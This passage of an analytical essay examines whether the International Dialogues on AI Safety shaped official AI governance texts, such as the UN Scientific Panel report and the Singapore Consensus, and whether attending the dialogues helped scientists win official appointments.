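The Venice signatories also proposed emergency preparedness agreements. National safety authorities would meet through a new international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. The signatories wanted research on verification so that states could check developers' claims about their systems, and eventually other states' claims. One possible method is to build monitoring features into AI chips.

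Verification became more prominent in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS, the scientists there called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Verification matters because a government has little reason to obey a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are obeying it. The scientists also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the start.

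The London meeting of April 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, delayed release. The English text from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research specifies "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

### How much of this was new?

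The appointees bring the dialogues' proposals into official work less than the statements' reputation suggests. The Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to match that share. But all four IDAIS conveners also made this demand outside the dialogues, in a letter they wrote with researchers including Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield. Mukherjee (2023) reported the letter in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* on 24 October, shortly after the Oxford meeting but a week before the meeting's statement appeared. Many of the same people worked on both texts at almost the same time, so it is hard to say whether the figure came from the dialogue or the letter.

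The Venice signatories acknowledged that their proposals drew on existing ideas. They described safety cases as common practice in other kinds of engineering, and presented their thresholds as building on "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. In May 2024, four months before Venice, an international group of experts, again including Bengio and Yao, had already urged governments to set up fast-acting AI oversight institutions with far more money. The University of Oxford (2024) publicised the group's comparison of the American AI safety institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

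Gardels printed a version of the Venice proposals in which research funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the version IDAIS adopted as its consensus statement, they would reach only "a significant fraction". Because wording can vary even between versions of the same statement, a search for exact phrases in official documents could miss a real connection.

The dialogues' own contributions were mainly the detailed list of red lines, the combination of thresholds with an international body to enforce them, and a text signed by both Chinese and Western senior scientists. An official document that contained the five Beijing red lines, or made market access depend on an international audit, would be fairly strong evidence of influence. General concern about misuse or loss of control is much weaker evidence, since many people outside the dialogues share it.

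### Four official products

Four questions help to show whether a dialogue influenced official work or the two are merely similar. Does the proposal appear in official work? Was it new when the dialogue adopted it? Did a signatory help to write the official passage? Could officials have found the idea elsewhere? The table gives short answers for the closest match in each product.

| Official product | Closest match to the dialogues | New to the dialogues? | Signatories' part in the writing | Other likely source |
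|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Concern about misuse and weak safeguards | No | Bengio has the final say on scope and wording | Warnings by many researchers before October 2023 |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024 | International institutions for AI | No | Zeng Yi was one of 39 members | Earlier proposals by governments and the UN |
| UN Scientific Panel's first report, 2026 | Methods of controlling AI agents lag behind their abilities | No | Bengio is one of 40 members and a co-chair | The International AI Safety Report |
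| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Safer design, data filtering and DNA screening | Mostly not | Eight of 14 steering committee members in 2026 | Existing research and national rules |

The dialogues' influence should be easiest to find in the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio has more control over it than any other signatory has over an official text. But the UK government commissioned the report to give countries a shared scientific understanding of the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, and barred it from recommending policy. Its writers can describe how a safety case works and how good the evidence for it is, but they can't tell governments to require one. The absence of the dialogues' proposals is therefore very weak evidence about what Bengio wanted.

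The High-Level Advisory Body had more freedom, because its job was to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. Its timetable limits which dialogues could have influenced its reports. According to the UN, members delivered an interim report in under two months, so by late December 2023, when only the Oxford statement existed. They wrote the final report in under three months and published it in September 2024, the same month as the Venice meeting, which therefore came too late to make much difference.

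Zeng had signed both the Oxford and Beijing statements by then, and could have argued for red lines inside the body. If he did, it had little effect on what governments set up afterwards. They created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion. Neither can register models, audit developers or restrict market access.

The Scientific Panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The findings cover seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing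 power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

One of the panel's arguments is close to the dialogues' thinking. The panel warned that by the time policymakers have the clear evidence they need, it may be too late to act. Three months earlier, the London signatories, including Bengio, had urged the world to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they emerge. But the idea is much older than AI safety. Environmental lawyers call it the precautionary principle, and any of the panel's 40 members could have suggested it.

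The Singapore Consensus has the closest connection to IDAIS. Singapore organised the scientific meeting behind it on 18–19 May 2026, a month after the London dialogue, and the steering committee included all four IDAIS conveners. Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Brian Tse, also on the committee, had signed earlier statements. Casper and Mindermann list nine more signatories among the other contributors.

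The two documents overlap considerably. In both, the scientists recommend filtering dangerous biological material out of training data, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping defenders fix software flaws before attackers use them. In both, they are also particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which developers cannot recall. The scientists in London called data filtering one of the few safeguards available for such models, and in Singapore they called it the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

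But these were established research topics. The London signatories wanted DNA screening to build on existing national rules. The same people also helped produce both texts a few weeks apart, so it is impossible to tell whether ideas went from London to Singapore or both groups drew on the same research.

The 2025 edition came out of a meeting in April 2025, three months before the Shanghai dialogue, and already had a section on technical methods for making systems safe during development. The Shanghai signatories' interest in safe design may therefore have come partly from a meeting that a government organised.

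The Singapore Consensus, an official product, includes the scientists' research priorities but not their more controversial political demands. Casper and Mindermann describe it as "not a policy document", and its executive summary supports that description. The summary contains general appeals for better standards, incentives and accountability, but no call for registration, a legal compact or conditions on market access.

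### Where the idea of a scientific panel came from

The scientific panel has gone further in official policy than any of the dialogues' own proposals. The dates allow for a connection with IDAIS. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, dates the Oxford meeting to 18–20 October 2023, which fits CHAI's account. About a week later, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed an international panel of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

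Sana Khareghani, who used to run the British government's AI office, attended the Oxford meeting. Someone at the meeting could in principle have passed the idea to Downing Street before Sunak's announcement.

The statements don't support that story. In Oxford, the scientists asked for an "international coordination process" and a global network of institutions for AI safety research and governance. Neither is a panel that assesses evidence on behalf of governments. The Beijing signatories wanted multilateral institutions that could enforce red lines, and the Venice signatories wanted a body where national safety authorities would meet. The body proposed in Shanghai would coordinate standards and verification. All of these would need more power than a scientific panel.

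The idea also had many earlier sources. In 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, also modelled on the climate panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI advisory body in 2020. In July 2023 Zeng suggested that the Security Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security. This is the closest that any signatory came to originating the idea, and he made the suggestion three months before his first dialogue.

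Two official projects followed, the International AI Safety Report and a separate UN panel that the High-Level Advisory Body had recommended. The UN panel's first report came almost three years after Sunak's proposal.

Dialogue participants did help, but they did so outside IDAIS. Bengio's interim report of May 2024 gave officials a working example before the UN agreed to a panel, and Robert Trager's workshop on international scientific assessments followed that July. Their work probably made the panel a more credible proposal.

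The signatories' preference, an international body that can enforce limits, has made far less progress. A scientific panel was always going to be easier for governments to accept, because it can study their AI policies but not change them.

### How office limits an appointee

Bengio worked under this constraint in 2026. In April he signed the London statement, which demanded a legal compact on testing and delayed release. In July he and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, presented the UN panel's report, which contained no policy recommendations. His views are unlikely to have changed in three months, but as co-chair he was speaking for 40 people under a mandate from the General Assembly and could not simply say what he wanted governments to do, as he could in the dialogue.

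The resolution that created the panel requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive", which limited the co-chairs' freedom to make recommendations. Tanner and colleagues say that the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, deliberately declined to make any because doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence. This suggests that the co-chairs agreed with the rule, since they could otherwise have tested how strictly it applied.

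They had good reason to be careful. The United States had voted against the panel in February, and within days of the Geneva meeting Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published an article arguing that the first report did not establish the panel's independence. If Bengio had used the report to promote proposals he had signed elsewhere, he would have helped both sets of critics.

The number and variety of authors also limit how far appointees can bring the dialogues' proposals into official work. Organisers of a dialogue can invite people who already worry about extreme risks and ask them to sign a strong statement, and anyone who disagrees can leave their name off. The UN panel is much more mixed, and some of its members know far more about inequality or online harms than about loss of control. A text that most of them can accept will usually be broader and more cautious than one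 from IDAIS.

Governments also have their own priorities. Before the Geneva meeting, organisers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A signatory who wants binding limits on powerful models is therefore addressing governments that are often more interested in access to AI.

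Bengio and colleagues stress that the experts have full discretion over the content of the International AI Safety Report, but that discretion is limited by the report's mandate. A chair who ignored the mandate would risk losing the support of the governments that the report is for. Zeng has even less influence than the chair because, as China's nominee, he can only comment on drafts.

These limits protect credibility with sceptical governments, which the dialogues can't easily supply. Such a government will probably take a finding that control methods lag behind AI agents' abilities more seriously if the same document doesn't also demand a treaty. An appointee may help the dialogues' cause more by improving the evidence than by repeating the proposals, though it would be very hard to trace any resulting policy back to the dialogues.

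At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, Tse used the official interim safety report as evidence for his own recommendation, though he held no post on the report. According to the transcript in *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*, he quoted the report on how uncertain the future of AI is, argued from this for the precautionary principle, and called for an international consensus on red lines.

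### Claims that governments used the statements

The strongest public claim of influence is still Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements in forming policy. The organisers published the remark after the Venice meeting, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, but named no policies. Zhang has good contacts in Beijing and may know of examples he can't discuss, but he also helped found the series, so he is not a neutral source.

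The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting has a similar problem. They wrote that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but did not name the officials or describe anything they did afterwards. The officials might have reacted the same way out of politeness towards visiting prize-winners.

The ITU's 2025 report on AI governance states that the Ditchley and Beijing statements have "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". It does not specify which negotiations, and its footnote cites only a 2025 paper on promising topics for US–China dialogues. The paper's lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Another author, Stephen Clare, also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report with Bengio. The claim may be right, but the ITU's endorsement adds little independent support to what people in the network already believed.

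The Oxford and Beijing signatories had already agreed on registration, audits and red lines before the Venice dialogue. Gardels therefore overstated the novelty of the Venice agreement when he called it the first ever consensus between leading Eastern and Western scientists on common ground for regulating AI. His magazine belongs to the institute that co-hosted the Venice dialogue.

China is the best place to test Zhang's claim, since he named it. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 in its collection of official Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The foreign ministry used the initiative to support UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI and to encourage the use of technology to prevent AI risks. The initiative appeared in the same month as the first dialogue, so officials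 had almost certainly drafted most of it before the scientists met. The Chinese government did not need IDAIS to persuade it on these points.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the dialogue's signatories called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. That same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference, which was taking place alongside the dialogue. The timing is weak evidence that the scientists influenced his proposal, because governments rarely draft one like it in a few days. Chinese officials also describe the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, which is quite different from checking whether they respect red lines. By the summer of 2026, twenty-nine countries had signed an agreement to establish it.

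The London signatories wanted early testing and shared information about flaws, and the US has adopted similar measures although no signatory has a listed post at its government's AI testing centre. In June 2026, less than two months after the London dialogue, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. It lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before its release, and requires the Treasury to set up a centre to coordinate the fixing of software flaws.

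However, the American testing centre already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to evaluate their models before release. The order also explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, whereas the London signatories wanted legal obligations. Such ideas can reach policy without a dialogue participant in office, so a similar passage in a report by Bengio or Zeng doesn't prove much by itself.

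Influence is still possible, because officials often use a document without citing it and a scientist may put a proposal to a minister in private. The case for Pugwash became convincing only when Evangelista could search Soviet archives for foreign scientists' arguments. Comparable evidence for IDAIS would be a ministry's internal paper, an early draft, or the testimony of an official who disagreed with a proposal until hearing it at a dialogue. Zhang, the ITU and the organisers have cited no such evidence.

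### Vocabulary, contacts and agendas

The dialogues' influence on vocabulary is easier to document. In an article on AI systems' behaviour, the World Economic Forum (2025) proposed red lines against unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. All three resemble red lines in the Beijing statement, which the article mentions as a source of a similar concept. Many officials and executives attend the Forum's meetings, so it can make a phrase familiar to the people who write policy, although it is not a government body.

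The closest match in wording is between the launch document of China's CnAISDA and the Venice statement of five months earlier, which Yao and Xue had both signed. The launch document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and early-warning thresholds in much the same terms. This is probably the best evidence that participants brought the dialogues' language into a body with government support. But CnAISDA had no power over developers, so it could not provide the enforcement that the Venice signatories had wanted.

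A shared phrase can also hide disagreement. A scientist who uses the term "red line" may mean that regulators should shut down any system that crosses it, while an official may mean only that crossing it would be unacceptable. This vagueness helps people from rival countries sign the same document, but it may make it harder for them to later agree on what to do.

In Singapore, the dialogues' contacts may have mattered more than their vocabulary. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese organisations. Four of the five, Yao, Xue, Zhang and Tse, had signed an IDAIS statement, and the fifth, Zhou Bowen, had attended the Shanghai dialogue. Singapore's officials needed prominent Chinese scientists willing to put their names to a joint text on AI safety, and the dialogues had produced a public list of them. Singapore already had good relations with Chinese universities,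 so it could presumably have found suitable people anyway, but the list would have made the search quicker.

There are signs that the appointees also influenced the UN's agenda. Tanner and colleagues held a private discussion among AI policy specialists after the Geneva meeting, and participants credited the Scientific Panel's report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Bengio had spent years pressing for attention to both, so it is reasonable to think he helped. But most groups outside government had also ranked safety first in their submissions, and the General Assembly had already made safe and trustworthy AI a subject for discussion, so a different chair might well have produced a report of similar scope.

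## Would the same people have been appointed without the dialogues?

Governments and the UN would probably have appointed most of these people anyway. Yoshua Bengio, Zeng Yi, Kwok-Yan Lam and Xue Lan all had official advisory roles before they first signed an IDAIS statement, and Andrew Yao was too well known to need much introduction. The dialogues are more likely to have helped people who were less well known or whom another participant chose. But some of them had attended the same unofficial conferences years before IDAIS, so it is hard to know which meeting helped.

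### The order of events

A dialogue can only have helped someone into a post if it came first.

| Name | First known official advisory role | First documented unofficial meeting | Later post | Does the order allow an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of Canada's AI advisory council, 2019 | Asilomar, 2017; IDAIS from October 2023 | Chair, International AI Safety Report, November 2023; UN Scientific Panel, February 2026 | Asilomar: yes. IDAIS: barely for the report, easily for the panel |
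| Zeng Yi | UNESCO expert group, March 2020, and perhaps a WHO group slightly earlier | Puerto Rico, January 2019; IDAIS from October 2023 | High-Level Advisory Body, October 2023; dean of Beijing-AISI, 2024 | Puerto Rico: yes. IDAIS: barely for the UN body, yes for Beijing-AISI |
| Kwok-Yan Lam | Consultant to INTERPOL, 2020 | IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Head of Singapore's AI safety institute, May 2024 | Yes, but he very probably ran the same centre already |
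| Xue Lan | Chair of the science ministry's AI governance committee, by September 2021 | IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Leading figure in CnAISDA, February 2025 | No for the committee, yes for CnAISDA |
| Andrew Yao | None known before the dialogues | IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Senior adviser, International AI Safety Report, by May 2024 | Yes |

A dialogue can only have helped someone get an official role if it came first, but that order is weak evidence that it did help. Yao's dates suggest an effect most clearly, because his first known official role came a few months after his first known dialogue. Yet, with his reputation, he needed help less than anyone else in the table.

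### Meetings before IDAIS

The test also depends on finding each person's first dialogue, which for some of these people was long before IDAIS. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and its *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists five people who later signed IDAIS statements: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It does not list Yao, Zeng, Xue, Lam or Ya-Qin Zhang.

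Asilomar was only loosely a diplomatic dialogue. Its guests included philosophers, an actor and many computer scientists, and Andrew Ng of Baidu seems to have been the only guest from a Chinese organisation. But officials could meet the scientists there. Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the US intelligence services, and Irakli Beridze, who headed a UN centre on AI and robotics, both attended.

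The institute's next conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2019, was more like IDAIS. The programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) includes a panel on cooperation between governments, and at least nine of the conference's speakers and moderators later signed an IDAIS statement. Bengio and Zeng took part in the same debate, on possible paths to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), nearly five years before they both signed the Oxford statement.

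The unofficial Puerto Rico meeting complicates the argument that dialogues played no part in Zeng's appointment, because he attended it 14 months before UNESCO gave him his first known UN role. The meeting may have raised his profile abroad. But the organisers presumably invited him because he already had a reputation, and there is no evidence that UNESCO knew or cared that he had been there.

The talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) are harder to check. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes teams of national security and technology experts who met in neutral countries. Nearly 40 people took part in the twelfth round, in Munich in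 February 2025, but CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) names only ten.

The ten included Fu Ying, who gave a speech, and Xue, who answered questions about China's AI sector over dinner. The round opened two days after CnAISDA's launch in Paris. Xue also sits on the Tsinghua centre's academic committee, so he may well have attended earlier rounds. If he attended the first, in 2019, he joined the dialogues before his committee published its ethical norms, which would make the last column of the table less certain.

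Earlier meetings also make it harder to find people who never took part in any dialogue. James Manyika of Google and Jaan Tallinn signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, but both were on the programme in Puerto Rico and later sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body with Zeng. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the British AI safety institute, also spoke in Puerto Rico. Paul Christiano, who served with Bengio on the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce, had been at Asilomar.

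Comparing IDAIS signatories with these four can show whether IDAIS added anything to the earlier meetings, but not whether unofficial meetings in general help people into office, because everyone compared had attended one.

The different series also partly overlapped. Nicolas Berggruen and the president of his institute were at Asilomar. The institute later helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

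### Measuring the effect

The effect of a dialogue on appointments is the difference in the chance of appointment between participants and non-participants of equal standing. For people with a given level of standing *s*, it is:

effect(*s*) = P(appointed | attended, *s*) − P(appointed | did not attend, *s*)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The overall effect on participants is the average of these differences, weighted by how many participants have each level of standing. It can be negative if attending harms a career. Researchers have to measure standing before the dialogue, because attending might raise it.

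The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,100 AI researchers are available for official posts, and 100 of them attend a dialogue.

| Invented group | Attended | Of whom appointed | Did not attend | Of whom appointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 20 (25%) | 120 | 30 (25%) |
| Lesser-known | 20 | 1 (5%) | 880 | 44 (5%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 21 (21%) | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) |

Attendance made no difference to the chance of getting a post among either the famous or the lesser-known researchers. In the bottom row, people who attended were almost three times as likely to get a post, a gap of 13.6 percentage points. That gap appears only because 80 per cent of those who attended were famous, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't.

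Now suppose governments appoint three of the 20 lesser-known participants instead of one. Their rate rises to 15 per cent, against 5 per cent for lesser-known people who stayed away. Even a gap this large could be luck. If each of the 20 had only a 5 per cent chance of a post, three or more would still be appointed about one time in 13. There are fewer real appointees than in this example, so counting them can't settle whether the dialogues made a difference.

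The Oxford dialogue can hardly have caused its signatories' higher rate of appointment to the UN's High-Level Advisory Body. One of the 19 signatories, or about 5 per cent, got a seat, compared with just under 2 per cent of nominees. Nominations had closed before the Oxford meeting, so the higher rate mostly reflects whom the organisers had invited. One person is also a tiny sample, and nobody outside the UN knows how many of the 19 were candidates.

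IDAIS had met four times by the time the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, so the dialogues had more opportunity to help. One of the 58 signatories (1.7 per cent) got a seat, compared with about 1.5 per cent of applicants. Signatories appear to have had no advantage if all 58 applied, but if only ten did, their success rate was 10 per cent.

Some organisers also look for people with influence. In May 2024, around the time of the first official talks in Geneva, Chinese and American experts met unofficially in Thailand to discuss AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants as influential experts with close government ties. A group like that will contain many past and future officials even if the meetings don't help anyone's career.

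### People with similar records

Manyika is a fairly good comparison for Zeng. Both spoke in Puerto Rico, and both signed the extinction-risk statement of May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety, which published it. Both then joined the High-Level Advisory Body, where Manyika, who had not signed the Oxford statement, got the more senior position of co-chair. He is a senior Google executive and Zeng is a Chinese academic, so the UN may have wanted them for different reasons. But Manyika had much the same public record on AI risk as Zeng and evidently did not need IDAIS to get a seat.

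The person most comparable to Yao is Gao Wen, who is also a computer scientist and university dean. His 2021 paper on self-improving AI suggests that he had the concern that IDAIS looks for, as well as the standing. Gao did not sign the first three IDAIS statements, yet he gained more formal access to government than Yao. Sheehan reports that Gao serves on several high-level advisory bodies for the Chinese government, whereas Yao has no known ministry post.

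At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Chinese officials who want rapid development may find Gao's view easier to accept. The comparison shows that a scientist can advise the Chinese leadership without joining the dialogues, but the two men's different views make it weaker evidence about whether joining would have helped Gao.

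Some participants in the dialogues did not get the same posts. Huang Tiejun of Peking University spoke in Puerto Rico, signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing and chaired the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Like Zeng, he is a Chinese AI scientist with international contacts, but he has sat on neither UN body. The most obvious difference is Zeng's earlier work on ethics for UN agencies, which probably mattered more than the dialogues both men attended.

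Attendance at the dialogues also does not explain why Bengio, rather than Geoffrey Hinton or Gillian Hadfield, leads an official scientific assessment. Hinton shared the Turing Award with Bengio, sat with him on Canada's advisory council from 2019 and has also signed IDAIS statements. Hadfield spoke in Puerto Rico and signed as many IDAIS statements as Bengio did in the first four meetings. Hinton and Hadfield may not have wanted such a job, since chairing an international report involves a lot of administration and diplomacy.

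Hand-picked comparisons can support almost any conclusion, because someone with a different view can pick different people. A fairer study would start with a fixed list. For example, researchers could take every AI scientist who signed the extinction statement in May 2023, five months before the first IDAIS meeting, and find out who later attended a dialogue. They could then compare how many attendees and non-attendees received official posts afterwards. All of them would already have expressed concern in public, and the researchers could also match them by citations, prizes and earlier government work.

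### What else could explain both

The extinction statement may have helped the same people get into both dialogues and official posts. Bengio, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang all signed it, and both organisers and officials could see from the list of signatories which prominent scientists were worried. Guest and colleagues' guide for organisers cites the statement as a sign of the concern that had created demand for work on AI risk. Singer and colleagues think that having senior Chinese figures on the list, and later at the Bletchley summit, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China.

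But signing a one-sentence statement takes only a few minutes, and the organisers wanted names that people would recognise. The statement probably reflected these scientists' reputations more than it built them. It is still useful for comparison because it shows what people were willing to say in public before IDAIS began, even if it changed nobody's career.

The paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* involved much closer contact. Bengio, Yao and Xue wrote it with Hinton and others, including the two other IDAIS conveners, and *Science* published it in May 2024. Writing it gave them a reason to work together outside the dialogues and a joint publication that officials could read.

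A version of the paper came out in October 2023. Sheehan places its release shortly before the first IDAIS meeting, although press coverage suggests it was a few days afterwards. Either way, the drafting must have started before the meeting. Xue did not sign the Oxford statement, so he was working with Bengio and Yao before his first known IDAIS dialogue. The paper may be why the organisers invited him to Beijing the following March.

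It is unclear whether a fair comparison should match people by co-authorship. If these scientists wrote the paper because they already knew and respected each other, their co-authorship reflects an earlier connection that researchers should allow for. But if the paper grew out of planning the dialogue, co-authorship is partly a result of the dialogue, and comparing only co-authors would hide some of the effect researchers are looking for. The first drafts and the first invitations would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

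ChatGPT, released in late 2022, probably did more than either text. In China, discussion of AI safety picked up quickly in the first half of 2023, and that June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on it with prominent Chinese and Western scientists. In Britain, the summit organiser Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had moved so fast because it expected companies to release much more powerful models in 2024, after spending 10 to 100 times as much on them.

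Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had set up a taskforce, held a summit and commissioned an international report, and the UN had an advisory body. Scientists and charities had also started IDAIS. All of these needed respected experts who could explain extreme risks, and there weren't many. This surge in demand would bring the same people into official bodies and unofficial dialogues at almost the same time, even if neither affected the other.

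### The best case for a dialogue effect

A meeting should matter most when the person choosing attended it and has few other ways to judge a candidate. This may apply to Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a writer on the International AI Safety Report who is much less famous than Yao or Zhang. Ng started working on the report long before Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed an IDAIS statement. But Tse had already spoken in Puerto Rico in January 2019, the day before Bengio spoke there.

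Bengio, who had the power to appoint writers, could therefore have known Tse for years before looking for someone from China to join the team. The conference had shared meals and evening receptions where they could have met. But being on the same programme does not mean that they talked, and the secretariat may have found Ng through Concordia's published work or an ordinary application. If a dialogue did help, it predated IDAIS.

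Bengio's choice of Chinese senior advisers is the best evidence that IDAIS itself affected appointments. Yao, Zhang and Xue had all written the October 2023 paper with him, but only Yao and Zhang had signed the IDAIS statement in Oxford, and only they became senior advisers, as we would expect if the dialogue had influenced his choice.

There are other explanations for these choices. Xue is a scholar of public policy, while Yao and Zhang are computer scientists, and Xue may have been too busy. He has also signed several statements since then without joining the advisers. If Bengio did rely on the dialogues, convening them with Yao and Zhang probably mattered more than meeting someone as a participant.

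Trust could explain why. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to build high-trust relationships, partly by encouraging participants to socialise, and say that inviting the same people repeatedly can make those relationships especially strong. The conveners have had more of this contact than almost anyone. A chair who has organised a dialogue with someone knows whether that person will answer messages, read a long draft and put their name to a text that other governments may dislike, things the chair could not learn from a shared prize or a long list of publications.

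The Brookings–Tsinghua talks suggest that trust is not always necessary. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes their survival to mutual interest instead, because both countries worry that AI could cause an unintended escalation. But those talks concern national security, where participants have good reason to be guarded. Scientists writing a report together need to rely on each other more, so this only partly answers the argument about trust.

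Some of Bengio's other appointments show that the order of events is weak evidence that a dialogue led to an appointment. Hinton signed his first IDAIS statement in March 2024 and was a senior adviser by January 2025, but he and Bengio had known each other for years. Bengio would very likely have thought of him without the Beijing meeting.

Canada's safety advisory group is a similar case. Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists Bengio and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, and six years later the minister appointed both to the group. Bengio may have suggested names. But Duvenaud was a founding member of the Vector Institute, Toronto's AI research centre, and two machine learning professors in Canada would surely have known of each other without the meeting in Puerto Rico.

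Leung's career suggests a slower route from the conference to government. In Puerto Rico, she was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and spoke on a forecasting panel with Hadfield and an OpenAI employee. She later joined OpenAI, then the British institute. If the conference helped her, it may have been by introducing her to OpenAI, and having OpenAI on her CV then impressed the government. There is no evidence that the conference did help, and a talented researcher in her field could have met people from OpenAI in many other ways.

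The dialogues had more time to influence later appointments, such as Bengio's to the UN panel. But by then, his work on the International AI Safety Report was enough to qualify him.

### Records that would settle it

Several sets of documents could show whether the dialogues made a difference:

- **British government messages about the choice of Bengio.** If officials first approached him before mid-October 2023, the Oxford meeting cannot have been the reason, although the planning for it still could have been.
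- **The report team's correspondence about advisers and writers.** It might show who first suggested Yao, Zhang and Ng, and whether anyone mentioned a dialogue.
- **The UN's nomination letters, shortlists and reviewers' notes.** These would show how many signatories applied for each body and whether reviewers regarded IDAIS as an advantage.
- **Singapore's plans for its safety institute.** A plan from before March 2024 to give the role to Lam's centre would rule out the Beijing dialogue as a cause.
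- **Attendance lists for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.** They would establish when Xue first took part, and which supposed non-participants had been there all along.
- **IDAIS invitation lists, including the people who did not come.**

The invitation lists would probably be the most useful evidence. Some scientists must have accepted an invitation and then missed the meeting because of illness, a visa problem or a clash of dates. The organisers had thought them worth inviting, and something close to chance kept them away. If governments later appointed these scientists about as often as they appointed those who attended, the dialogues had little effect on appointments. There may be too few such scientists for a firm answer, and the organisers have good reason to protect their invitees' privacy.
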